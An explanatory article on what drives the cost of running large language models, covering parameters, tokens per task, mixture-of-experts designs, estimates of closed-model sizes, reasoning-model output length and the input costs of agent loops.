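# Model size, tokens per task and efficiency gains: what drives the cost of running AI

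## What the cost of an AI task is made of

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. Each prediction takes a predictable amount of arithmetic, which runs on specialised chips, and the chips and their electricity cost money. Since 2019, when the American company OpenAI announced its model GPT-2, the largest models have become thousands of times larger, and they write far more text on each task. Over the same period, the price of any given level of performance has fallen several-fold each year. Whether AI is becoming cheaper or more expensive therefore depends on which cost you measure.

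### Parameters, tokens and operations

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers it learned during training. The parameters form large tables, and the model produces text mostly by multiplying inputs by these numbers and adding up the results. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation.

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens. *Model Pricing*, the price page of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, equates a token with roughly three to four characters of English. A short word such as "word" is usually one token, while "antidisestablishmentarianism" may take several. Developers charge per million tokens, at a higher rate for those the model writes than for those the customer sends.

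A language model needs about two FLOP per parameter to process each token, because it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the same count.

Many large models no longer use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Moonshot AI's technical summary of Kimi K3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, lists 896 experts, of which 16 process any given token. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 104 billion, less than 4%, are active, meaning they are used for a given token. The rule of two FLOP per parameter applies only to active parameters,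 so Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion FLOP per token, while a model that used all 2.8 trillion parameters would need 5.6 trillion.

### Training and inference

Training sets the model's parameters. The developer runs text through the model, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Calculating these adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction, which is why Kaplan and colleagues put training at six FLOP per parameter per token.

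The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that if every person on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best performance available at its release. That is roughly 10^26 operations, and it covers only the final training run. Developers use many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and models they never release.

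The developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over everyone who uses the model, but inference, the running of the finished model, adds a cost with every use. A hypothetical $300 million training run would come to a dollar each across 300 million people, about the number who used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in early 2025, and 50 cents each across twice as many. The cost of inference per question does not fall in this way, because the millionth question takes as much arithmetic as the first. Tom's Hardware's *The enduring paradox of the AI economy* gives the example of a company that schedules a $1 task every 15 minutes to refresh a dashboard and pays $96 a day, or $2,880 a month.

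Electricity use gives a rough comparison of training and inference. According to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, training a model comparable to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, drew 20 to 25 megawatts for around three months. Answering a billion ChatGPT messages a day drew about 12.5 megawatts, assuming 0.3 watt-hours per message, an estimate that leans high. On those figures, inference would use as much energy as the final training run after five or six months, and it continues for as long as the model stays in service. Training also takes six FLOP per parameter per token, while inference takes two, so once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens for its users as it was trained on, inference has taken more computation than training.

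### The cost identity

Put together, these pieces give an approximate formula for the computing cost of a single task:

**cost of a task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed × cost per useful FLOP**

The first three terms multiply to give the number of operations, an approximation that *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) treats as standard for inference. The last term, the cost per useful FLOP, converts operations into money. It is the chip's hourly rent divided by the operations the chip actually completes in that hour, because the renter also pays for the time the chip spends waiting for data.

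In an example based on Epoch AI's assumptions about the model and the chip, a model with 100 billion active parameters writes an answer of 500 tokens, or roughly 400 words.

- The answer takes 2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10^14 FLOP.
- The chip is Nvidia's H100, which data centres rent out by the hour. Its maximum is 989 trillion FLOP per second. At a utilisation of 10% it completes about 10^14 useful FLOP per second, so the answer occupies it for about one second.
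- In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, by an index that EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) cites. One second therefore costs about $0.00077.

The answer costs less than a tenth of a cent, and would cost almost exactly a tenth of a cent at the median advertised rent of $3.53 an hour. Its share of the chip's time is one second, but the customer waits longer because the chip handles many requests together.

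The 10% utilisation figure is the least certain input. Epoch AI supports it with the prices of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that any company may download and host. If chips rented for $2 an hour and were fully used, generating a million tokens would cost a host about 22 cents in computation. Hosts charged $3.50 on average. They compete with one another and probably earn thin margins, so most of the gap is likely the cost of chip capacity that they pay for but cannot use.

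"Tokens processed" includes input tokens. The 500-token example left them out, which is reasonable for a short typed question but greatly understates the cost of most commercial use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, the average request in late 2025 had a prompt of about 5,400 tokens and a response of 600, according to figures that *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reproduces. At the same rate per token, those 6,000 tokens cost about 0.9 cents, twelve times as much as the example. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, can process a million tokens before it finishes, which would cost about $1.54 with the same model.

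The identity omits two things. The first is the arithmetic of attention, the operation that relates each new token to the tokens before it. Attention requires multiplications and additions that involve no parameters, and their number grows with the length of the context, the text the model is processing. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the attention term equals the parameter term when the context length in tokens is twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens and could ignore the attention term. A standard model with a width of 7,168, the figure for Kimi K3's attention layers, would reach that point at about 86,000 tokens, and contexts of that length are now common in programming work. Epoch AI estimates that a query with 10,000 tokens of input uses about 2.5 watt-hours and one with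 100,000 uses almost 40, about sixteen times as much energy for ten times the input.

The formula also leaves out memory traffic. A chip has to fetch parameters from memory before it can multiply anything by them, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that when a model writes its output, one token after another, the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. A low utilisation figure such as 10% accounts for part of this cost, but it applies equally to all tokens, while actual prices vary by type of token. For Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* records $15 per million output tokens, $3 per million input tokens, and $0.30 per million for input that the system has recently processed and stored. With the chip and rent from the example, the formula gives about $1.60 per million for all three. Moonshot's prices also have to cover its other expenses and any profit,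 so the levels need not match. The fifty-fold gap between the highest and lowest prices is a better measure of how much variation the formula leaves out. The formula is useful for estimating orders of magnitude and seeing which factor has changed, but it predicts actual bills poorly.

### Seven years of growth in two of the factors

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that parameter counts grew 4,000-fold and the tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold in the seven years from GPT-2 to the best models of late 2025. He showed no derivation for either figure, and both are best read as orders of magnitude. Ord was discussing measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes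 half the time. Over the same period, this rose from a few seconds of software work to a few hours.

Spread evenly over seven years, they come to:

- parameters: 4,000^(1/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year
- tokens per task: 100,000^(1/7) ≈ 5.2 times a year

Ord did not multiply the growth in model size by the growth in tokens per task. A reader using the cost identity will want to, because it multiplies size by tokens. The product is 4,000 × 100,000 = 4 × 10^8, or growth of about 17 times a year. If cost had grown that much, a task that took a hundredth of a cent of computation in 2019 would take $40,000 today.

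The product of 17 times a year differs from the growth in cost, partly because the identity uses active parameters and Ord's figure almost certainly counts total ones. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and used all of them on every token. Four thousand times that is 6 trillion, which is plausible as the total for a very large mixture-of-experts model but not as the number used for each token. Kimi K3 has 27 parameters in total for every active one. If the largest models in Ord's comparison were equally sparse, active parameters would have grown about 150-fold, or twofold a year, and the product would drop to about 11 times a year. This correction lowers the product, but its size is a guess because developers of the leading closed models do not publish these numbers.

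The product also leaves out the last term in the identity, the cost per operation, which has fallen. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost per FLOP falls with each new generation of chips, and that better software for running models lowers the cost per token. To keep the cost of a frontier task level, these savings would have to reach 11-fold or 17-fold every year. Long contexts raise the cost, because attention arithmetic that the identity leaves out makes each token of a long task cost more than the rule of two implies. Ord allowed for "massive efficiencies" and claimed only that a rising cost at peak performance was "eminently plausible". The two growth figures support that claim, but they are not enough to work out how fast the cost rises.

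### Two questions about cost

Ord's figures follow the best model of each year, and the best model of 2025 did work that GPT-2 could not do at any price. A buyer with one particular job in mind needs the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price at a given date of reaching a stated score or finishing a stated task. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI model that can, for the first time, perfectly rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. Prices for a given capability have been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year, and at the tenfold rate the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Suppose that a firm pays the $50,000, then two years later pays $80,000 for the newest model to do something much harder, such as building the economic model itself. The second payment is part of frontier expenditure, the money that developers and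 customers spend to train, test or run the best models, whatever level those models reach. The firm's bill has risen by 60%, while the price of the original job has fallen by 99%. In the identity, the fixed-capability price holds the result constant while engineers reduce the active parameters, the tokens and the cost per FLOP as far as they can. Frontier expenditure depends on how many parameters and tokens people choose to pay for once each of them has become cheaper.

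## How model size has changed since 2019

Until about 2022, developers usually published how many parameters their largest models had. The companies behind the best closed models, which customers can use but not download, have mostly stopped doing so. A reported size may therefore be disclosed by the developer, estimated by outsiders from measurements of the model, or guessed from rumour or from assumptions about what the developer had the chips to build.

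### Larger models, same amount of text

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. By early 2022, AI21 Labs had built Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind had built Gopher with 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia had built MT-NLG with 530 billion, about 350 times as many as GPT-2. The developers disclosed all of these figures.

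The amount of training text hardly changed. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists 300 billion tokens each for GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher, and 270 billion for MT-NLG. This was consistent with the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to put most additional computation into model size. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

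### The Chinchilla result

Hoffmann and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, studied how best to divide a fixed training compute budget between parameters and tokens. With the same compute, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and analysed the results in three ways. In one analysis, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets. At every budget, the prediction error was lowest at an intermediate size. Larger models used up the budget before they had trained on enough text, and smaller ones had too few parameters to make full use of the text.

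The three analyses roughly agreed that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the budget calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the training schedule. Developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters as training goes on, and the result is best when this schedule ends at the same point as the training text. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so measurements taken early in a run looked worse than a properly scheduled short run would have. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this contributed to the earlier advice favouring size.

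DeepMind's researchers tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and MT-NLG across a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. It also needs about a quarter as much arithmetic per token as Gopher, because it has a quarter of the parameters.

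Following Chinchilla's advice slows the growth of models considerably. Training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. With five times the computation, a developer would train a model about 3.3 times larger under the older advice, but only 2.2 times larger (the square root of five) under Chinchilla's. Over seven years, models would grow roughly 4,200-fold under the older advice and 280-fold under Chinchilla's.

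### Training past the optimum

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given training budget. The ratio doesn't include the cost of running the model, so a developer who expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on more tokens per parameter.

Suppose that a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters performed just as well after training on three times as much text (an invented multiple). Its training would take one and a half times as much computation, but each token it processed for users would take half as much. The lower computation per token would offset the extra training computation after about 4.2 trillion tokens. Google reports processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, according to Epoch AI's study of global inference capacity. At that rate, processing 4.2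 trillion tokens takes just under an hour.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models "deliberately overtrained", and the practice is now normal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives training ratios for 257 models whose developers disclosed both size and the amount of training text. The median dense model between 10 and 100 billion parameters was trained on 210 tokens per parameter, about ten times Chinchilla's ratio. The median was 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion parameters and about 6,800 below 1 billion. Parameter count alone has therefore become a poor guide to how much computation went into a model, or to how good it is.

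### Mixture of experts, step by step

Developers also found a way to add parameters without adding much arithmetic. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a well-documented example. It has 61 layers, which process each token one after another, and all but one of them contain experts. In such a layer:

1. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers, and attention adds information from earlier tokens.
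2. A router, which is a small table of parameters, uses the list to calculate a score for each of the layer's 384 experts.
3. The layer sends the list to the eight experts with the highest scores and to one shared expert that handles every token. The other 376 do no work on this token.
4. The layer combines the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the sum on.
5. The next layer has its own router and its own experts, and makes a new selection.

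The dimensions published in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) show where the model's parameters are. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. With 385 experts in each of 60 layers, the experts hold about 1.02 trillion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. Each token passes through nine experts per layer, which together have about 24 billion parameters across all layers. Attention and the other parts that every token uses bring the total used per token to 32.6 billion.

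Total and active parameter counts have diverged because adding experts raises the total and leaves the active count almost unchanged. The Kimi Team measured the benefit of adding experts by keeping eight active and varying the total. A model using one expert in 48 reached the same prediction error with 1.69 times less training computation than a model using one in 8, but only 1.15 times less than a model using one in 32. The gains shrink as the model becomes sparser, while the memory and engineering work required continue to grow. All the experts have to be in memory because the model may use any of them for the next token.

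Kimi K2 largely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. It has 54% more parameters in total but fewer active ones (32.6 billion against 37 billion). Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.7 times as many total parameters as Kimi K2 and 3.2 times as many active ones, so a larger share of its parameters is active.

Models with more than a trillion total parameters already existed in 2021. Hoffmann and colleagues mention two mixture-of-experts models from that year, Switch Transformer with 1.7 trillion parameters and GLaM with 1.2 trillion. Switch Transformer had more total parameters than Kimi K2, which came out four years later.

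### Smaller flagships in 2024 and the return to size

OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4, its flagship of 2023. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is a rumour. Vladimir Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out what sizes would have made sense in each year. He starts from the chips a leading company probably had and calculates a training budget. He then assumes that a model in which about one parameter in eight is active should train on 120 tokens per active parameter. With six FLOP per parameter per token, this gives:

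**active parameters = √(training FLOP ÷ (6 × 120))**

The chips rumoured to have been used to train GPT-4 imply about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which in turn implies 170 billion active parameters and about 1.4 trillion in total. This estimate is close enough to the model's rumoured size to make that rumour believable, though both rest on unofficial information.

For 2024, the same method gives 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total. The servers of the time could not run such a model at a reasonable speed. Nesov calculates that two linked servers of Nvidia's H100 chips had room for about 1.3 trillion parameters, even at four bits per parameter. He concludes that the flagship models of 2024 were either much smaller than their training budgets justified or slow and expensive, and he thinks OpenAI's GPT-4o was one of the small ones. The model sizes disclosed that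 year are within the limit. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion in total. This is weak evidence for his conclusion, because Meta's training budget was only about a fifth of the one Nesov assumes for the leading companies.

The limit rose when data centres installed Nvidia's newer racks, which each link 72 chips and hold 14 to 20 terabytes of fast memory. One or two racks can hold 20 trillion parameters or more. For the largest models of 2026, Nesov assumes a training budget of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which gives 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total. He guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is this size.

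The total parameter count depends heavily on how sparse the model is. If one parameter in 30 were active, the training tokens per active parameter would double to 240 under Nesov's rule. The same budget would then give about 950 billion active parameters and 28 trillion in total. The active count would fall by just over a quarter, while the total would almost triple. Nesov's active figure is therefore more reliable than his total, if he has the training budget right and Anthropic did not train on far more tokens than is optimal.

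Open models have also grown, and their sizes are disclosed. Moonshot AI wrote in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the preceding twelve months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it has the same 2.8 trillion parameters. Liu (2026), reporting on the release for China News Service, described Kimi K3.1 Pro as still the world's largest open model.

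### Inferring the sizes of closed models

A model's price puts a loose upper limit on its active parameters, since a company is unlikely to sell tokens for long at less than they cost to produce. Estimating the actual number from the price is much harder. SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, at $3 per million input tokens, while Mythos 5 costs $10. If price were proportional to active parameters, Mythos 5 would have about 350 billion, roughly a quarter of what Nesov guesses. He reconciles his guess with the price by supposing that Anthropic runs its models very cheaply and earns a gross margin that may exceed 70%.

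Whether that is possible depends on how well the chips are used. At the H100 rent and 10% utilisation used earlier to price a 500-token answer, a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters would cost about $20 per million input tokens, twice the $10 Anthropic charges. Epoch AI fitted its own calculations to measured runs of a Kimi model and found that chips reached 65% of their maximum during the arithmetic. At 65% utilisation, the cost drops to about $3. An outsider cannot tell from the price alone which figure is closer to the real cost. Anthropic also cut the input price of its Opus models from $15 to $5 between versions 4.1 and 4.5, but that could reflect a smaller model, better chips or a thinner margin.

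A model's speed also puts an upper limit on its size, because a larger model's parameters take longer to fetch from memory. Nesov guesses that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, had around 7 trillion parameters. He calculates that a model of that size could write at most 44 tokens a second on the servers probably available at the time. If GPT-4.5 was faster, it was probably smaller. But estimating size this way requires knowing the hardware, the number of bits per parameter, and how many tokens the system produces on each pass.

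Outsiders who know a model's total size and routing can still misjudge its active parameter count by a factor of two. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article published before Moonshot released the model's parameters, estimated that 50 billion were active. The disclosed figure is 104 billion. The estimate is exactly 16/896 of the 2.8 trillion total, which matches the 16 of 896 experts that each token uses. That calculation leaves out the parts that every token passes through, including the attention layers and two shared experts. Those parts make up more than half of Kimi K3's active parameters.

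A third approach estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it gets right. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, reasons that a model can't work out an obscure fact, such as the year a small university opened, so the fact has to be stored in its parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 factual questions. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Among mixture-of-experts models, the score tracked total parameters better than active ones, so the method estimates totals. It gives 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026 (90% interval 1.5 to 15 trillion), and 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11 trillion).

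Those intervals are wide, and the history of the GPT-5.5 estimate suggests that they should be wider. Li's first version put the model at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that it raised negative scores to zero. This increased small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to size, so high scores implied much larger models. They also judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. After correcting both problems, they estimated GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion. They did not trust that number either, and took the size of the change as evidence that the method was imprecise. Li then removed 89 questions and changed the scoring, which produced the current estimate of 4.7 trillion.

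Refusals also distort the results. Claude Opus's estimated size falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion between versions 4.6 and 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals by the later models. The method can distinguish a model with a few hundred billion parameters from one with several trillion if both answer, but it cannot show whether GPT-5.5 is larger than Claude Fable 5.

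### Growth since GPT-2 on both counts

GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters are the starting point for both counts.

| Model | Year | Total | Active | Basis | Total, relative to GPT-2 | Active, relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | disclosed | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | disclosed | 117 | 117 |
| MT-NLG | 2022 | 530 billion | 530 billion | disclosed | 353 | 353 |
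| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 70 billion | disclosed | 47 | 47 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 170 billion | total rumoured, active guessed by Nesov | 1,200 | 113 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | disclosed | 270 | 270 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | disclosed | 447 | 25 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | disclosed | 693 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | disclosed | 1,867 | 69 |
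| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 4.7 trillion | unknown | estimated by Li | 3,100 | unknown |
| Mythos 5 | 2026 | 10 trillion | 1.3 trillion | guessed by Nesov | 6,700 | 870 |

From GPT-2 to Kimi K2, total parameters multiplied by about 2.8 a year and active parameters by 1.6. If Nesov is right about Mythos 5, the yearly rates up to mid-2026 are 3.3 for total parameters and 2.5 for active parameters.

When Ord published his 4,000-fold figure in December 2025, no developer had disclosed a model close to the 6 trillion parameters it implies. That is almost six times the size of Kimi K2. The figure is possible as a total parameter count for the largest closed models of 2025. Nesov's guess for GPT-4.5 implies an increase of about 4,800-fold. Li's highest main estimate for a 2025 model is 3 trillion parameters, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This would be a 2,000-fold increase, but the interval around the estimate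 extends to 9.6 trillion.

Ord's 4,000-fold increase is far too high for active parameters on any of this evidence. Nesov guesses that GPT-4.5 has 900 billion active parameters, which would be a 600-fold increase, and even Mythos 5 would reach only about 870-fold. Adjusting Ord's figure for Kimi K3's sparsity, as above, reduces it to about 150-fold. If one parameter in eight is active, as Nesov assumes, the increase would be 500-fold, or 2.4 times a year. Arithmetic per token has increased even less among open models, and Kimi K3 uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020.

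## Why models generate more tokens per task

Computation per token has grown much more slowly than total model size, so most of the extra computation a model now does on a task comes from processing more tokens. GPT-2 answered immediately, while a 2026 model may first write thousands of tokens of reasoning, try the problem several times, or work through dozens of steps with software tools.

### Direct answers and chains of thought

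According to Tom's Hardware, a short chatbot question and its answer together use 200 to 2,000 tokens, while a question that needs some web research uses 1,000 to 4,000.

A model does no more computation per token for a hard question than for an easy one. If it has to answer 17 × 24 immediately, it must do all the work while generating the few tokens of the answer. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it can read those results back and only has to add them. This written working is called a chain of thought, and it lets a model do more computation for a harder problem.

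In mid-2025, the open-model developer Nous Research tested this kind of reasoning on six problems based on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, its paper on the test, reports that the models needed fewer than 10,000 tokens per problem on average. Nous Research chose easier problems because the harder ones from the 2025 competition would have taken some models more than 30,000 tokens.

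### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Writing more helps only if the model uses the extra text well, and developers teach it to do so through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Attempts in which the model checks a step or drops a failing approach succeed more often, so training reinforces both behaviours, which use extra tokens. A model that has learned to write a long chain of thought before answering is called a reasoning model.

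Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) divides the improvement of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model from Anthropic, into gains from better training and gains from longer output. Ord assumes that Anthropic built it from the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was not a reasoning model. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it generated, using a logarithmic scale for tokens, and the points lay close to a straight line. He used this line to estimate Sonnet 3.7's score at the older model's token count. The difference between that estimate and the older model's actual score is the gain from training. The rest of the improvement comes from generating more tokens, up to 30 times as many on the first test below.

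| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested that each part contributed about half. They measured the effect of training by switching off Sonnet 3.7's thinking. Even then, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length, and Ord's method corrects for this.

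His percentages still come from a single pair of models, and the 92% is probably too high, because scores cannot rise in a straight line to 100%. The gain is also harder to divide than the table suggests. Sonnet 3.5 could not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, since it had not been trained to use the extra length. Training made that length useful, but the customer pays for it with every question. The shares describe how much of the gain depends on paying for the extra length each time, and they are a poor guide to what would have happened without the training.

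Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times faster than before. But heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and larger inference budgets all arrived within a few months of each other, so these trends cannot show how much each contributed. On the fourth measure, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, progress did not speed up, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. This result would fit Ord's view if the restrictions kept models from using extra tokens productively. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers had not focused their training on such conditions.

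Developers now let customers choose how much a model reasons. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings on its Intelligence Index, a collection of difficult tests. The model wrote 13.1 million tokens at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest, about 11 times as many, and its score rose from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest added one point to the score and $1.04 to the cost per task.

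### What the o1 charts show

If more reinforcement learning could raise scores without lengthening the output, developers could pay for the improvement once, during training. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, a paper by Ord, argues that this is poor value for money. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME problems against computation, on a logarithmic axis that covers roughly a 100-fold range.

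In the inference chart, 100 times more computation raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. In the training chart, 100 times more reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to about 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord treats the gain from training as half the gain from inference. Gaining 60 points through training would then take four tenfold increases instead of two, so 10,000 times more reinforcement learning would match 100 times more inference. Likewise, ten times more reinforcement learning would raise accuracy only as much as about three times more inference.

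Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data are too thin for such a precise exchange rate. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord was estimating slopes from a small number of points. The result is sensitive to those estimates, since a slope of exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase gives about 4,300 times more reinforcement learning instead of 10,000. Ord also compared o1 with OpenAI's later models o3 and GPT-5 and found a broadly consistent pattern, but those models come from the same company, and outsiders do not know exactly how much reinforcement learning they received.

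Epoch AI also objects that training methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. It cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable tests, though the study used far less computation than OpenAI did. Doubling the slope in the o1 training chart would lower Ord's figure of 10,000 to about 100, making the two kinds of spending equally effective. OpenAI also had little reason to economise at first, because reinforcement learning was still a small part of its training costs.

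Epoch AI and Ord disagree more about the size of the effect than about its direction. Epoch AI accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer output, and that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. Its estimate of the return on inference is, if anything, higher than Ord's, because his charts mostly leave out methods such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. Epoch AI is more optimistic than Ord about how long the extra tokens will be needed, since later models often reach the same score with fewer.

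### Parallel and repeated attempts

A developer can run several attempts at the same problem in parallel and choose an answer, such as by taking the most common one or testing each. Ten attempts take ten times as many output tokens as one. Anthropic used parallel attempts with Claude Opus 4.5 on a two-hour engineering exam it gives job candidates. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, the model beat everyone who had ever taken the exam, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*.

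The alternative is to let one attempt run longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on five sets of tasks and let them submit new answers repeatedly. They raised the limits typically used in published tests from 16,000 tokens to 10 million for a set of medical questions, from 64,000 to 5 million for a set of expert-knowledge questions, and from 1 million to 10 million for research-level mathematics. The limit was 100 million for a simulated attack on a computer network, which they analysed separately.

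Scores on the expert-knowledge questions, the mathematics and a set of command-line tasks continued to rise well beyond the usual limits. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate how much models have improved. Splitting a given total number of tokens among parallel attempts worked best on the medical and expert-knowledge questions, and worst when the model had to act in a software environment that kept its state from step to step. A likely reason is that each new attempt in such an environment has to repeat exploration that earlier attempts already did.

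### Why agents read far more than they write

Agents use the most tokens per task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured eight models on 500 real software problems, with four runs of each problem. On average, an agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model solving a coding problem in a single reply and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code, and most of the extra tokens were input.

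A language model keeps no memory of its own between calls. An agent therefore works in a loop:

1. The software sends the model its instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the task.
2. The model writes a short request, such as a command to open a file.
3. The software carries out the request and adds both the request and the result to the text.
4. The software sends the whole text back to the model, which writes its next request.

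Everything that enters the text early therefore counts as input again at each later step. *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads*, by SemiAnalysis, describes 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. SemiAnalysis built a public benchmark, AgentX, from recordings of this kind. The vLLM team (2026), which develops open-source software for running models, reports that the median AgentX session has 43 turns. The median request contains 142,000 input tokens and gets 444 output tokens in reply, a ratio of 320 to 1. In 44% of sessions, the main agent also starts subagents, additional copies of the model that work on part of the task with their own context.

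For comparison, Epoch AI models ordinary use as 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, a ratio of 8 to 1.

### An example with and without caching

Suppose that an agent starts with 23,000 tokens of instructions and code, and takes 40 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and receives 2,500 tokens from a tool, so the context grows by 3,000 tokens. With n steps, a starting length S and growth g per step, the total input is:

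**total input = n × S + g × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2**

The input comes to 920,000 + 2,340,000 = 3.26 million tokens, compared with 20,000 tokens of output. This total is much larger than the last request, which is 140,000 tokens long, because the model has received most of that text many times.

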